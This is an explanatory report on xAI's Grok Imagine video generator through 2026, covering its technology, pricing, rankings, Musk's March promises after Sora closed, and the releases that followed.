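# Grok Imagine in 2026: Musk's March plans and the November layoffs

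## What Grok Imagine is and who ran it

Grok Imagine is an image and video generator from xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. People use it through the website and phone app for Grok, xAI's chatbot, and through the social network X, which belongs to the same company. A user describes a scene, or uploads a picture and writes what should happen in it, and receives a few seconds of video with sound within a couple of minutes. Developers can also pay to send requests to Imagine from their own programs through an application programming interface (API).

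SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its planned public share sale, Imagine makes images, video clips of up to 15 seconds and matching audio from text, reference pictures or existing footage. Users edit existing footage with written instructions. xAI's *Grok Imagine API* (2026), which announced the developer service, gives examples that include removing an unwanted object, turning a sunny scene to fog and bringing a line drawing to life.

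### How a video model makes a clip

xAI has disclosed nothing about the technology inside Imagine, as the AI newsletter The Batch noted in *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*. One blog post, BASENOR's *Grok Imagine Now Generates Videos* (2026), from a seller of Tesla accessories, names xAI's Aurora model as the engine. That is doubtful, since ETCentric's *Grok Imagine from xAI Offers Video Generation, ‘Spicy’ Mode* (2025) describes Aurora as the older image generator that Imagine replaced. Most video generators, though, use some version of a method with the name diffusion, and its outline is enough to explain where the costs come from.

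Engineers first train the model on a very large collection of real clips with written descriptions. They add random noise to the clips, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that only static remains. The model estimates the noise from a noisy clip and its description. A program then compares the estimate with the noise the engineers added and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the model can give a good estimate of the clean clip from a noisy one and its description.

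To make a new clip, the system runs the process in reverse. It starts from a block of pure noise, shaped like a video, and turns the user's text into numbers that the model can use. The model estimates the noise, the program subtracts part of it, and the slightly cleaner result goes through the model again. This typically takes dozens of passes. The early passes settle the layout and broad movement, and the later ones fill in texture and edges. With image-to-video, the user supplies a starting picture, which the system feeds in alongside the text. The picture already fixes the look of the scene, so the model only has to generate the movement. Most systems do this on a compressed version of the video and expand it into full pixels at the end.

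The work runs on GPUs, the specialised chips companies use to train and operate AI models, and each second of video takes a lot of computation. At 24 frames a second, the rate BASENOR gives for Imagine, a ten-second clip has 240 frames, each with more than 900,000 pixels at a resolution of 1,280 by 720. The model has to process the frames together on every pass, because a face or a coat would otherwise change from one frame to the next. Doubling the length of a clip therefore at least doubles the GPU time, and often more than doubles it.

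### From the launch to version 1.0

When xAI launched Imagine in August 2025, only subscribers to its SuperGrok plan and to X's Premium+ plan could use it. It generated still images from text or voice prompts. ETCentric reported that videos needed a starting picture, either from the user's gallery or from Grok. Imagine also had a "spicy" mode for adult content. Sultanli (2025), in *xAI has launched a video and image generator for iOS*, cited a 15-second limit for videos but added that most clips users shared ran about six seconds. BASENOR gave the resolution as 480p, or 480 rows of pixels.

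On 28 January 2026 xAI opened the API. In its announcement, the company put unusual emphasis on speed and price, saying business partners had told it that good quality was of little use "if latency and cost make iteration painful" (latency is the wait between a request and its result). The first clip is rarely the right one, so people change the wording and try again, perhaps ten or twenty times, and every attempt takes time and costs money.

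xAI had a price advantage over Google and OpenAI. The Batch put Imagine at $4.20 per minute of finished video with sound, against $12 for a preview version of Google's Veo 3.1 and $30 for Sora 2 Pro, the costlier version of OpenAI's video model. Imagine was faster than Sora 2 Pro but slower than two other rivals. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured average waits of 110 seconds for Imagine, 448 for Sora 2 Pro, 89 for the Chinese model Kling 2.5 Turbo, and 39 for Vidu Q2.

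Version 1.0 followed on 2 February. In a post reproduced by TechSpot (2026), xAI promised ten-second clips, a resolution of 720p and "dramatically better audio". Earlier clips had probably been closer to the six seconds of the examples than to the 15 that Sultanli had cited at the launch. xAI's creative ambassador, Dogan Ural, joined several shots into a 50-second film in which an android wakes, flies over a landscape and plays the cello to a large audience. Oliver Campbell, who works for the games company Capcom, liked how the model kept a cartoon figure intact inside a realistic scene, but found the result "very messy" by the tenth second. TechSpot noticed that lips and speech did not quite match in xAI's own demonstration clips. On 2 March, xAI added a feature that continues a clip from one of its frames, which let users reach 15 seconds.

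### What 1.245 billion videos means

In the same post, xAI announced that Imagine had generated 1.245 billion videos in the previous 30 days, an average of 41.5 million a day.

The number is xAI's own count of the system's output, not of its users. It presumably includes failed attempts, which may well outnumber the clips people kept, given how people work with these tools. As a rough check, about 89 million people used Grok's AI features in the last 30 days of 2025, according to SpaceX's prospectus. If all of them had made videos, the average would have been 14 each. Many surely used only the chatbot, so those who did make videos averaged many more.

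The 30 days ended as version 1.0 came out, so nearly all of these clips came from the earlier, weaker version, and the count doesn't show how people received the new one. Grok was also in trouble with regulators at the time over sexualised images of real people, and Social Media Today (2026) asked how many of the videos were of that kind. xAI's post didn't break the count down by content, length or whether anyone had paid. If the count is accurate, it shows heavy use and therefore a heavy load on xAI's chips.

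### Serving, training and gross margin

How much that load cost, and whether users' payments covered it, depends on which costs one counts. AI companies use their chips for both training and serving. Training, which builds a model, can occupy a large block of GPUs for weeks or months and brings in no revenue until the model goes on sale. Serving, also called inference, means answering users' requests with a finished model, and its cost rises with every clip. A GPU busy with one job can't do the other, so a company short of chips has to choose between improving a product and running it.

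Gross margin is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service, so it excludes research, developers' salaries and training. A ten-second clip sold through the API at $4.20 a minute brings in 70 cents. xAI hasn't published how much computing a clip requires, but if making one occupied eight GPUs for 30 seconds, for illustration, it would use 240 GPU-seconds, or a fifteenth of a GPU-hour. SpaceX's prospectus uses a rental price of $3.33 per GPU-hour, the median among specialist cloud companies in 2025. At that price, the clip would cost about 22 cents to make, leaving a gross margin of 48 cents, or 68 per cent of revenue.

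Subscribers, by contrast, pay a flat fee, so each clip they make adds 22 cents of cost and no revenue. The margin on a subscription therefore shrinks with use, and the heaviest users can easily cost more than they pay.

This is also why the 1.245 billion videos cannot be converted into a sales figure. At six seconds each, they would total about 125 million minutes, or some $520 million at the API price for a single month. SpaceX reported revenue of $818 million for its entire AI segment, including X and its advertising, for the first three months of 2026. Even allowing that the older, coarser clips were worth less than the API price, most of the videos must have earned xAI very little each.

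A product can have a healthy gross margin even if the business it belongs to loses a lot of money. The same AI segment had an operating loss of $2.47 billion in those three months. That figure combines Grok, X and the data centres, so it doesn't show how Imagine did on its own, but it suggests how large the costs that gross margin excludes can be.

### How blind votes rank video models

xAI's claim to be among the best rested largely on public rankings. Artificial Analysis and another testing site, LMArena, show a viewer two clips that different models have made from the same prompt, hide the models' names and ask which clip is better. From many such votes they compute a rating for each model, the Elo score, which chess players have long used. Only the gap between two scores has a meaning. If one model leads another by *d* points, then

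chance of winning a vote = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

With no lead the chance is 50 per cent, and with a lead of 400 points it is about 91 per cent.

When The Batch compared the scores, Imagine ranked first on LMArena's image-to-video list with 1,400 points, practically tied with Google's Veo 3.1 at 1,395. A five-point lead implies that viewers would prefer Imagine's clip to Google's about 50.7 percent of the time (1 / (1 + 10^(−0.0125)) ≈ 0.507). Distinguishing that edge from chance by the usual statistical standard would take more than 18,000 direct votes between the two models.

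For clips made from text alone, LMArena ranked Imagine fourth, nine points behind Veo 3.1, which is again close to even. Artificial Analysis ranked it first in both categories. Raters showed a clearer preference in xAI's own test of video editing, where they chose Imagine over Runway's Aleph model 64.1 per cent of the time. That corresponds to a lead of about 100 points, though xAI was testing its own product. All these votes concern clips of a few seconds. They are good evidence that Imagine had caught up with the leading models on short video by February 2026, but very weak evidence about whether it could keep a story coherent for several minutes.

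### The company and the team

SpaceX announced the purchase of xAI on 2 February, the day version 1.0 came out. People familiar with the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The former xAI has since changed its name more than once. SpaceX called it SpaceXAI for part of 2026, and by November it was part of a group named SpaceX Super Intelligence.

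Nine days after the purchase, Musk told xAI's staff that the company would have four main teams. The Star's *Musk reorganizes xAI after SpaceX merger and ahead of blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that Aman Madaan would lead work on Grok's main model and voice, and Manuel Kroiss would lead coding models and machine learning infrastructure. Toby Pohlen took charge of Macrohard, a project to automate whole companies' processes with AI. Guodong Zhang, an xAI co-founder, took charge of Imagine.

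So video had its own team, led by a founder, at the same level of the organization chart as the chatbot. But it was not the company's top priority. Executives at the meeting described coding as a priority, and Musk predicted that Grok's coding model would be state of the art within two or three months. The executives said Imagine had produced six times as many images as Google's popular Nano Banana.

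According to The Deep Dive's *xAI Confirms Layoffs During Reorganization as Half of Founding Team Departs*, six of xAI's 12 co-founders had left by then, two of them that same week, and Musk confirmed that the reorganisation had involved layoffs. Hang Gao, an engineer who had worked on Imagine's video generation, was among those who left. Musk's explanation was that some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones. xAI still had more than 1,000 employees and was hiring.

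Musk gave a harsher account a month later, writing on X on 12 March that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt from the foundations. Fortune (2026) reported that he compared the process to one Tesla had gone through. Zhang announced his departure the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026).

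## What Musk promised and claimed in March 2026

Musk posted about Imagine on X every few days in March 2026, before and after Zhang left. Most of the posts were a few words long, and several included a clip. He praised the product for two weeks. Then, after OpenAI announced the end of Sora, he began to talk about xAI's plans.

### Posts before the Sora announcement

At the end of January, Musk said that "rapid improvements" were coming every week, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk Claims xAI's Grok Imagine 1.0 Generates More Images and Videos* (2026). On 5 March he wrote "Grok Imagine improves again" and, eleven minutes later, "Grok Video" with a gold medal. Both posts appear in BASENOR's *Grok Video & Grok Imagine Get Major Upgrades* (2026). Two days later he said that Imagine was getting better "almost every day", according to BASENOR's *Grok Imagine Is Improving Daily* (2026), but he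 didn't say what had improved.

On 11 March Musk posted a video with the words "Grok Imagine in a pond for 30 secs". BASENOR's *Grok Imagine Gets 30-Second Video* (2026) announced on that basis that subscribers could now make 30-second clips, but the post describes one video and doesn't mention a new limit or whether the model made the 30 seconds in one go. On 19 March, according to BASENOR's *Grok 'Imagine' Can Now Generate Minute-Long AI Stories* (2026), he shared a "Minute-long story made w Grok Imagine", which doesn't establish a new limit either. Users could already extend clips from a frame and edit several together, as Ural had done for the 50-second android film in February. In the last week of March, the Indian press still listed ten-second videos among Imagine's features.

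### OpenAI closes Sora

OpenAI told its staff on 24 March that it would discontinue Sora, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The decision covered the phone app, the website and the API. The app was six months old and had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT. OpenAI later set closing dates of 26 April for the website and app and 24 September for the API, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The closure ended an agreement under which Disney was to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. A source told Axios that no money had changed hands.

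OpenAI explained shutting down Sora by citing growing demand for computing power and a need to focus, in a statement printed in TechFinitive's *So long, Sora*. It added that Sora's researchers would continue "world simulation research to advance robotics". Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying he loved Sora but the company had to "concentrate our compute and our product capacity" on automated researchers and companies. Neither statement gave a figure for Sora's losses.

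The widely repeated claim that Sora was losing $1 million a day came from the Wall Street Journal. Kotaku's *OpenAI’s video plagiarism app Sora was reportedly losing $1 million a day* quotes the Journal's sentence, which attributes the number to one anonymous source, "a person familiar with the matter", without specifying which costs it included. The Journal also reported that Sora's daily users had peaked at a million and then fallen to fewer than 500,000. If both figures are right, OpenAI was losing more than $2 per user each day.

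But a shortage of chips, rather than money, may have decided OpenAI's closure of Sora. Tangermann's *Slopped Out*, citing the same Journal report, says OpenAI closed Sora to free chips for coding and business products built on its next model, and that the bills were secondary. Heath (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, written the day after the announcement and a visit to OpenAI's headquarters, also gives GPUs as the reason. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* adds that OpenAI had cancelled training runs for new video models. The press accounts and OpenAI's public statements agree on the chip shortage, so it is a much better established reason than the million dollars a day. It should also have worried anyone working on Imagine, because a video product that covers its own costs can still lose its chips if another product would earn more from them.

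Sora's closure left a modest opening for rivals. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that Sora averaged 4.7 million monthly users in March, according to Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026). Kling, the Chinese video app, already had 7.8 million.

### "We are doubling down"

Musk responded within a day. "The next @Grok Imagine release will be epic," he wrote on 25 March. "We are doubling down." Those two sentences were the entire post, as reproduced in Business Today's *As OpenAI exits Sora, Elon Musk turns spotlight on Grok Imagine* (2026). Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI ‘Doubling Down’ on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026) presented it as a plan to upgrade the generator and take advantage of OpenAI's exit from Sora.

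He also wrote "Big release next week", according to *Elon Musk Teases 'Big' Update For Grok Imagine* (Kanchwala, 2026), which dates the post to the day after OpenAI's announcement. That day was a Wednesday, so "next week" meant 30 March to 5 April. On 26 March Musk added that the new model "will be even more beautiful". *xAI’s “Imagine” Model and Why Platform Integration Is the Real Story* pointed out that this post gave no launch date, test results or technical details.

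On 27 March an X user named shirish gave a different date, writing that Imagine would get "a major upgrade in the first half of April" in a post that also compared the prices of video models. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Reacts To OpenAI Shutting Down Sora* (2026) reproduced the post beside Musk's own words, where a reader could easily mistake it for an xAI announcement.

Musk made his longest statement on 30 March, replying to a user who asked why he was still pushing Imagine when others were leaving video. He wrote that the future of AI is "primarily video understanding and generation" and called both "essential tools for AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can match people at most intellectual work). His reason was that photons, the particles of light, offer much more bandwidth than any other way of communicating. He also wrote that Imagine was "positive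 gross margin for @xAI, not a money loser".

### Which statements anyone can check

These posts mix several kinds of statement, and only some of them could turn out to be wrong.

| Kind | Musk's words | Date | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated promise | "Big release next week" | about 25 March | Whether xAI released something substantial by 5 April |
| Undated promise | "The next @Grok Imagine release will be epic" | 25 March | Nothing, beyond taste |
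| Undated promise | "We are doubling down" | 25 March | Spending, staff and chips, none of which he specified |
| Undated promise | "will be even more beautiful" | 26 March | Blind votes between the old model and the new |
| Claim of fact | better "almost every day" | 7 March | A log of changes, or repeated tests |
| Claim of fact | Imagine has "taken gold" | 25 March | The ranking sites |
| Claim of fact | "positive gross margin" | 30 March | xAI's accounts |
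| Argument | Video is the main future of AI and essential to AGI | 30 March | Reasoning, and in time the course of research |

Very little of this was specific. Musk gave one deadline and described what would arrive by then only as "big." He didn't promise a clip length, a resolution, a price or a feature. He gave no budget, number of engineers or quantity of GPUs for "doubling down," though the phrase sounds like a commitment of resources. He also didn't say how long the effort would last or who would lead it, although Zhang had announced his departure 13 days earlier.

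Musk also didn't mention the obscene images of people who hadn't consented, which had brought Imagine most of its bad press. Business Today noted that Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily banned the tool over them. India's technology ministry had sent X a formal notice, and the European Commission had opened an investigation.

### Does general AI need video?

On 30 March, Musk argued that most of AI's future lies in video. He reasoned that light can carry more information per second than any other means of communication, and that video is a record of light, so an AI has to work with video to be generally intelligent.

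The physics is fine. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that the most a channel can carry is

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

where *C* is the capacity in bits per second, *B* is the width of the band of frequencies in use, and *S*/*N* is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Audible sound spans about 20,000 hertz and visible light about 400 trillion. With equally clear signals, light therefore has some 20 billion times the capacity.

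We can't judge what is worth sending through a channel from its capacity. Light also carries printed words to the eye, and optical cables carry text and computer code between data centres. If the bandwidth of photons made a kind of content important, it would make text and code important too.

Perhaps Musk meant that video itself contains more information than text, and by a crude count it does. Uncompressed video at 1,280 by 720 pixels, with 24 bits per pixel and 24 frames a second, is about 531 million bits per second. Someone reading 250 words a minute takes in about 200 bits per second of plain text. Ordinary compression might cut the video to 3 million bits per second, which is still 15,000 times as much as the text. But much of what remains is the exact texture of leaves, skin and carpet. In the extreme case, television static, nobody would learn anything from the video, but it hardly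 compresses at all, so by this count it holds more information than a film of a surgeon at work.

A better argument for video, which doesn't depend on photons, is that people write down only part of what they know. Few books explain how far a full cup can tilt before it spills or how a towel hangs when someone lifts it by one corner, but ordinary footage shows such things constantly. Robots and driverless cars have to act on what their cameras pick up, so they need to understand video. Whether AGI requires this too depends on the definition, since an AI that did all office work but couldn't fold a towel would count as AGI only under some definitions.

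All of this concerns understanding video, which means answering questions about footage, predicting what comes next or choosing an action. Imagine generates video. The two capabilities can be sold separately. On Google's March 2026 price list, for example, some Gemini models accepted video and replied in text, while Veo made clips. Musk grouped "understanding and generation" together in his post but didn't explain why understanding video requires generating it.

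There is a serious case for connecting them. A model trained to remove noise from real clips does better if it has learned how the world behaves. For example, it will estimate the next moments of a falling glass more accurately if it represents weight, hardness and the position of the table. On this view, with enough footage, the most efficient way to get the picture right is to build a rough simulator of the scene. Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, and two colleagues discussed this in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, whose introduction describes "spacetime tokens building internal world simulators". Spacetime tokens are the small blocks the system divides a video into, each covering a patch of the picture over a short time. If Peebles and his colleagues are right, a robot could use such a simulator to try out an action before taking it.

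However, a model can learn what things usually look like without learning why they move as they do. For example, a glass may fall convincingly in a familiar kitchen but pass through the table in an unfamiliar one. Training rewards accuracy in every pixel, including leaves and carpet that make no difference to a decision. Viewers vote for attractive clips, and most will overlook a shadow that falls the wrong way. A system could also learn to predict the few things that matter in a scene, such as where the glass will land, without drawing the scene, much as most people can follow a film but couldn't paint a frame of it.

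The step from generating to understanding is plausible, but Musk gave no evidence for it, and researchers still don't know how far it holds. Even if it holds completely, it supports doing research on video models, not running a clip generator for the public. OpenAI had separated the two six days earlier, when it announced the end of the Sora product but kept the team on world simulation. Musk could reply that a public product brings in money and shows which clips people like, but neither reason has to do with the bandwidth of light.

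"Primarily" is the weakest part of the claim. gentic.news' *Elon Musk Predicts 'Vast Majority' of AI Compute Will Be for Real-Time* also attributes to Musk a forecast that most AI computing would go to watching and generating video in real time. That could come true simply because video takes so much computation, even if the advances in reasoning came from somewhere else.

### What a positive gross margin leaves out

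A public product's margin matters if the product is meant to pay for research. A service can easily have a positive gross margin and still lose money, though Musk presented "positive gross margin" as the opposite of "money loser". Here is an invented account for one month of a video generator.

| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| API sales | 2 |
| Share of subscription fees | 8 |
| **Revenue** | **10** |
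| GPUs for serving users | −6 |
| Storage, data transfer and payment fees | −1 |
| **Gross profit** | **3** |
| Researchers' and developers' pay | −3 |
| GPUs for training the next model | −6 |
| **Result** | **−6** |

The gross margin is 30 per cent, and the service loses $6 million. Its owner could truthfully make the first half of Musk's statement but not the second. Closing the service to stop the loss might be a mistake, because serving customers brings in $3 million a month more than it costs. The owner could instead stop training new models and lay off most of the developers. The service would then show a profit until customers moved to better generators.

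Even the gross margin depends on accounting choices. A SuperGrok subscription covers both the chatbot and Imagine, so the company has to decide how much of the fee to credit to each. Suppose subscriptions in the invented account bring in $20 million and the company credits 40 per cent to video, which gives the $8 million above. If it credited 20 per cent instead, video revenue would fall to $6 million against direct costs of $7 million, and the margin would turn negative with no change in the service. The margin also depends on how free users are treated, because a company may book their GPU time as marketing instead of as a cost of the service.

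xAI published no revenue, cost or profit figures for Imagine, as International Business Times UK noted, so nobody outside the company could test the claim. Musk didn't name a period either. That could matter, because xAI had just changed who could use the product. On 25 March LatestLY's *Elon Musk Says Next Grok Imagine Will Be Epic* (2026) reported that surging demand had led the company to restrict Imagine to SuperGrok subscribers. Removing free users cuts the cost of serving and leaves revenue alone, so the margin may well have turned positive only that month. The claim is believable on those terms. It is also a modest one for a company whose AI business as a whole was losing billions of dollars.

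Musk's claim about gross margin also can't be compared directly with the Sora figure he was answering. The reported $1 million a day is a loss after unspecified costs, which may have included training, while gross margin excludes training. Sora and Imagine could have looked quite similar on the same measure, but no one outside the two companies had the data to check.

### The prices that circulated

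The 27 March post gave the same three prices per minute as The Batch's *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, but called them the "cost to produce" the video. These are the prices developers pay, and the companies' own costs may be quite different. If anything, a low price makes a positive margin harder to achieve.

The number for Imagine matches the official price lists, but the one for Veo 3.1 does not, and the comparison for Sora is less clear-cut. The table gives list prices for video with sound at 720p, the highest resolution Imagine offered through its API.

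| Model | Per second | Per minute | In the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | $0.07 | $4.20 | $4.20 |
| Sora 2 | $0.10 | $6 | – |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | $0.15 | $9 | – |
| Sora 2 Pro | $0.30 | $18 | $30 |
| Veo 3.1 | $0.40 | $24 | $12 |

xAI's *grok-imagine-video* also lists a cheaper rate of 5 cents a second, or $3 a minute, at 480p, and small extra charges when the user supplies a picture or a video. For Veo 3.1, $12 is exactly half of Google's standard price and matches nothing on its list. The $30 for Sora is real, but OpenAI's *Sora 2 Pro* charges it for a larger picture, 1,792 by 1,024 pixels, from the more expensive of two models. OpenAI's *Sora 2* gives 10 cents a second for the ordinary one.

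Imagine was therefore the cheapest of the five, as its supporters said. But the sevenfold gap with Sora comes from comparing xAI's only model with OpenAI's premium one at a higher resolution. Imagine cost 30 per cent less than ordinary Sora 2 at the same resolution. The post understated the gap with Google's standard model, which cost nearly six times as much as Imagine, though the Fast version cost only about twice as much.

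### Where Imagine stood in the rankings

Musk claimed that Imagine had "taken gold" on 25 March, the same day as the "doubling down" statement. BASENOR's *Grok Imagine Takes Gold* (2026) explained this as first place for video, video editing and image-to-video on DesignArena, another site that ranks models by blind votes. Kanchwala supports part of this, reporting that Imagine had recently overtaken Sora and Veo 3.1 there.

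BASENOR also reported that Imagine had an Elo score of 1,329 for image-to-video on Artificial Analysis, and called it the highest on the site. The only source the article lists is Musk's post, so the score is unconfirmed. BASENOR left out the runner-up's score, so the size of the claimed lead is unknown. The score also can't be compared with the 1,400 points Imagine had on LMArena in the winter, because each site has its own scale.

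Earlier in March, BASENOR had put the same score at 1,336. If both numbers are right, Imagine's score fell by seven points during the weeks when Musk said it was improving almost daily. The rankings therefore don't support his claim of daily progress. The drop doesn't refute it either, because seven points is the difference between winning 50 and 51 per cent of votes, and a model's score can fall when new rivals arrive even if the model is getting better.

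Imagine ranked first in both categories on Artificial Analysis when version 1.0 launched, so it was probably still at or near the top for short clips in late March. Overtaking Sora counted for less once OpenAI had decided to leave the market, but Runway, Kling and Google were staying, and *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator* reports that models from all three ranked below Imagine at launch.

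## What was released between April and August 2026

xAI kept the one deadline Musk had set in March, but it did so with an image generator. The next video model came out in June, and video at 1080p only on the last day of July. By then the company was calling itself SpaceXAI, though its website and developer documents kept the older name.

### The "big release" of early April

Musk had announced a "Big release next week", which meant by Sunday 5 April. On Friday 3 April, xAI added Quality mode to the website and phone apps. xAI's *Introducing Quality mode on Grok Imagine* (2026) called the model behind it the company's most advanced for images and promised finer detail, better text inside pictures and more control. According to BASENOR's *xAI Imagine 2.0* (2026), users could switch in the prompt bar between Quality mode and the older model, which xAI now called Speed mode.

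Musk met the release date he had given, but the release didn't improve the video model. Whether it was a big release is subjective. Bloomberg had described it beforehand as an upgrade to xAI's video generator, a natural reading because Musk was responding to the end of Sora and posting clips at the time. Kanchwala's prediction was more accurate: better image quality and closer attention to instructions.

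Quality mode also fits the "major upgrade in the first half of April" that the X user shirish had predicted. No new video model came out in that fortnight. A copy of xAI's developer *Release Notes* lists speech recognition and a voice model for April, and a coding tool and voice cloning for May, but nothing new for video in either month. The list is incomplete, since it omits an image model that xAI opened to developers on 6 May. Still, *xAI Launches Grok Imagine 1.5 Preview Image-to-Video Model* (Baruo, 2026) described the June model as building on version 1.0, with nothing in between.

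Hours before Quality mode came out, Musk made two new promises, according to BASENOR. He said that a professional mode with 1080p images and video would arrive "later this month" and that Imagine 2.0 needed only a few more weeks of training. Imagine 2.0 would bring major upgrades in speech and audio and keep faces and details more consistent. 1080p video arrived on 31 July. The first model numbered 2.0 appeared in August and was an image model.

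Musk announced two smaller additions the same day. Grok could now help users write prompts, and users could speak their requests. According to BASENOR's *Grok Imagine* (2026), Musk recommended voice input for children who can talk but are "too young to write complex prompts". Imagine had already accepted spoken prompts for still images at its launch in August 2025. BASENOR's *Grok Imagine Easter Templates Are Live* (2026) reported that Easter templates followed on 5 April. A template is a ready-made instruction to which the user adds a picture or a few details.

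### Agents and developer access in May

Around 1 May, Musk announced a trial version of Agent Mode. Until then, someone making a short film had to write a prompt for every picture and clip. In Agent Mode, the user describes the whole project, and Grok plans the steps and generates the parts. Codersera's *Grok Imagine Agent Mode* (2026) lists four starting templates: an imaginary world, a short film with several scenes, an influencer-style product video and a brand identity. xAI did not publish its own announcement at the launch, so Musk's post was the only official source.

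On 6 May xAI began selling Quality mode through its API. xAI's *Grok Imagine Quality Mode API* (2026) aimed the mode at companies that need product pictures and advertisements. It also cited a ranking by Arena, the voting site formerly called LMArena, that placed xAI among the top five laboratories for images. The ranking is outside evidence that the model was competitive, but it doesn't show how much Quality mode improved on Speed mode.

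BASENOR's *Grok Launches 'Imagine Agent Mode' Beta* (2026) reported that users had made more than 300 million images in Quality mode by 7 May, or about nine million a day over 34 days. xAI had counted 41.5 million videos a day in January, but that was before it restricted free use, so the two figures don't show whether people preferred images to video.

### Video 1.5

Musk was talking about a version 1.5 in March, according to BASENOR's *Grok Imagine V1.5 Is Coming*. A preview reached developers on 3 June. According to the model directory LLM Reference, it turned a still image into a clip of six to 15 seconds, at 24 frames a second and up to 720p, and generated the video and sound in a single pass. Users could describe the camera movement and pacing in words, and The Decoder reported that they could join several shots into a longer scene with a consistent look.

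Unlike the older model, the preview couldn't make a video from text alone. A developer with only a written description had to generate a still picture first, then send it to the video model in a second request.

Grok Imagine 1.5 also cost more than the older model. The Context's *Grok Imagine 1.5 Shows the Real Pricing Shape of API Video* (2026) quoted xAI's official prices as 8 cents a second at 480p and 14 cents at 720p, plus a cent for the starting picture. The reseller AI/ML API's *Grok Imagine Video vs Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Preview* listed the older model at 5 and 7 cents. The price of a ten-second clip at 720p therefore rose from 70 cents to $1.40, not counting the picture. At $8.40 a minute, Imagine's newest model was no longer the cheapest of the well-known generators, since ordinary Sora 2 had cost $6 a minute in March.

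The higher price could have raised the gross margin Musk had boasted of. In the earlier illustration, a ten-second clip cost 22 cents to make and left a margin of 68 per cent. At the new price and the same cost, the margin would be 84 per cent. But a better model may well need more computing per clip, and xAI hasn't said whether this one does.

On 16 June xAI ended the preview and opened the model to all developers. It promised fewer distortions during a clip, more believable weight and momentum, and speech that matched lip movements better (*Grok Imagine Video 1.5*, 2026). xAI demonstrated the model with a trailer based on the *Odyssey*. The website and phone apps got a separate version, Video 1.5 Fast, which made a six-second 720p clip in about 25 seconds, down from more than 40 with the previous model. Going from 40 seconds to 25 is a 60 per cent increase in speed, though xAI said the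 change "almost doubles generation speed".

The 40 seconds is also far below the 110 that Artificial Analysis had measured for Imagine in the winter. The two figures could both be right, because xAI's is for six-second clips and waits through the API can differ from waits in the app. For the same reasons, comparing 25 seconds with 110 doesn't show that Imagine had become four times as fast.

xAI also promised folders for projects, a searchable library and the option to run several prompts at once. These matter to someone who makes 20 attempts at a shot and has to find the good one a week later. For professional users, WinBuzzer's *AI VIdeo* (2026) thought the lack of 1080p the clearest remaining obstacle.

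### References and 1080p in July

xAI removed that obstacle on 31 July, when it announced 1080p video, video from text alone, and image and voice references in *Imagine Video 1.5 with References* (2026), all still under version 1.5 of the model.

Text-to-video restored a capability that version 1.0 had offered, and it combined two steps that developers had been doing by hand. Imagine first makes a still picture from the description, and the video model then animates it. The image model determines how the scene looks at the start, so a weak still also weakens the clip.

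Image references were a more useful addition. A reference only shows the model what someone or something looks like, whereas a starting picture becomes the first frame of the clip and so fixes the person's opening pose and position. Users could supply up to seven references, such as pictures of an actor, a jacket and a room, and ask for a new shot that combined them. They could then keep the actor and change the room for the next shot. A voice reference did the same for speech.

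On 1 August, Tech Dev Notes, a site that tracks changes in software documents, found that the small print limited clips made with references to 720p (*xAI Docs*, 2026), although the headline had promised references and "up to 1080p" together. A filmmaker therefore couldn't use references to keep a character consistent and also get the higher resolution in the same generation.

xAI also limited access to voices. In the apps, references were first available to American subscribers to the two more expensive plans, SuperGrok Heavy and SuperGrok Plus, and xAI promised them to everyone else within days. At first, only developers who were "trusted partners" in the United States could use voices, and they could choose only from xAI's presets, up to three per clip. Tech Dev Notes found that the preset voices were open to all developers by 6 August. Developers still needed xAI's approval to use their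 own recordings. xAI gave no reason, but a tool that can combine anyone's voice with anyone's face could obviously be used for fraud.

xAI's *grok-imagine-video-1.5* lists 1080p video at 25 cents a second, or $2.50 for ten seconds and $15 for a minute. That is less than 2.25 times the 720p price, although a 1080p frame has 2.25 times as many pixels.

| | Version 1.0 | 1.5 preview | 1.5 general release | 1.5 July update |
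|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Early February | 3 June | 16 June | 31 July |
| Video from text alone | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Longest single clip | 10 seconds | 15 seconds | No change announced | No change announced |
| Highest resolution | 720p | 720p | 720p | 1080p, or 720p with references |
| Sound | Yes | Yes, in the same pass | Yes, with clearer speech | Yes, with a choice of voices |
| Wait for six seconds at 720p | Over 40 seconds | No figure | About 25 seconds (Fast version) | No figure |
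| API price per second at 480p | $0.05 | $0.08 | $0.08 | $0.08 |
| API price per second at 720p | $0.07 | $0.14 | $0.14 | $0.14 |
| API price per second at 1080p | – | – | – | $0.25 |

### What the votes measured

Outside voters put the Video 1.5 preview straight into first place on Artificial Analysis's image-to-video ranking, according to BASENOR's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026). Blockchain News reported that it scored 1,330, ahead of models including Veo, Sora and the Chinese model Seedance 2.0. By late July it had dropped to second place with the same score, according to the comparison site CloudPrice's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Preview*.

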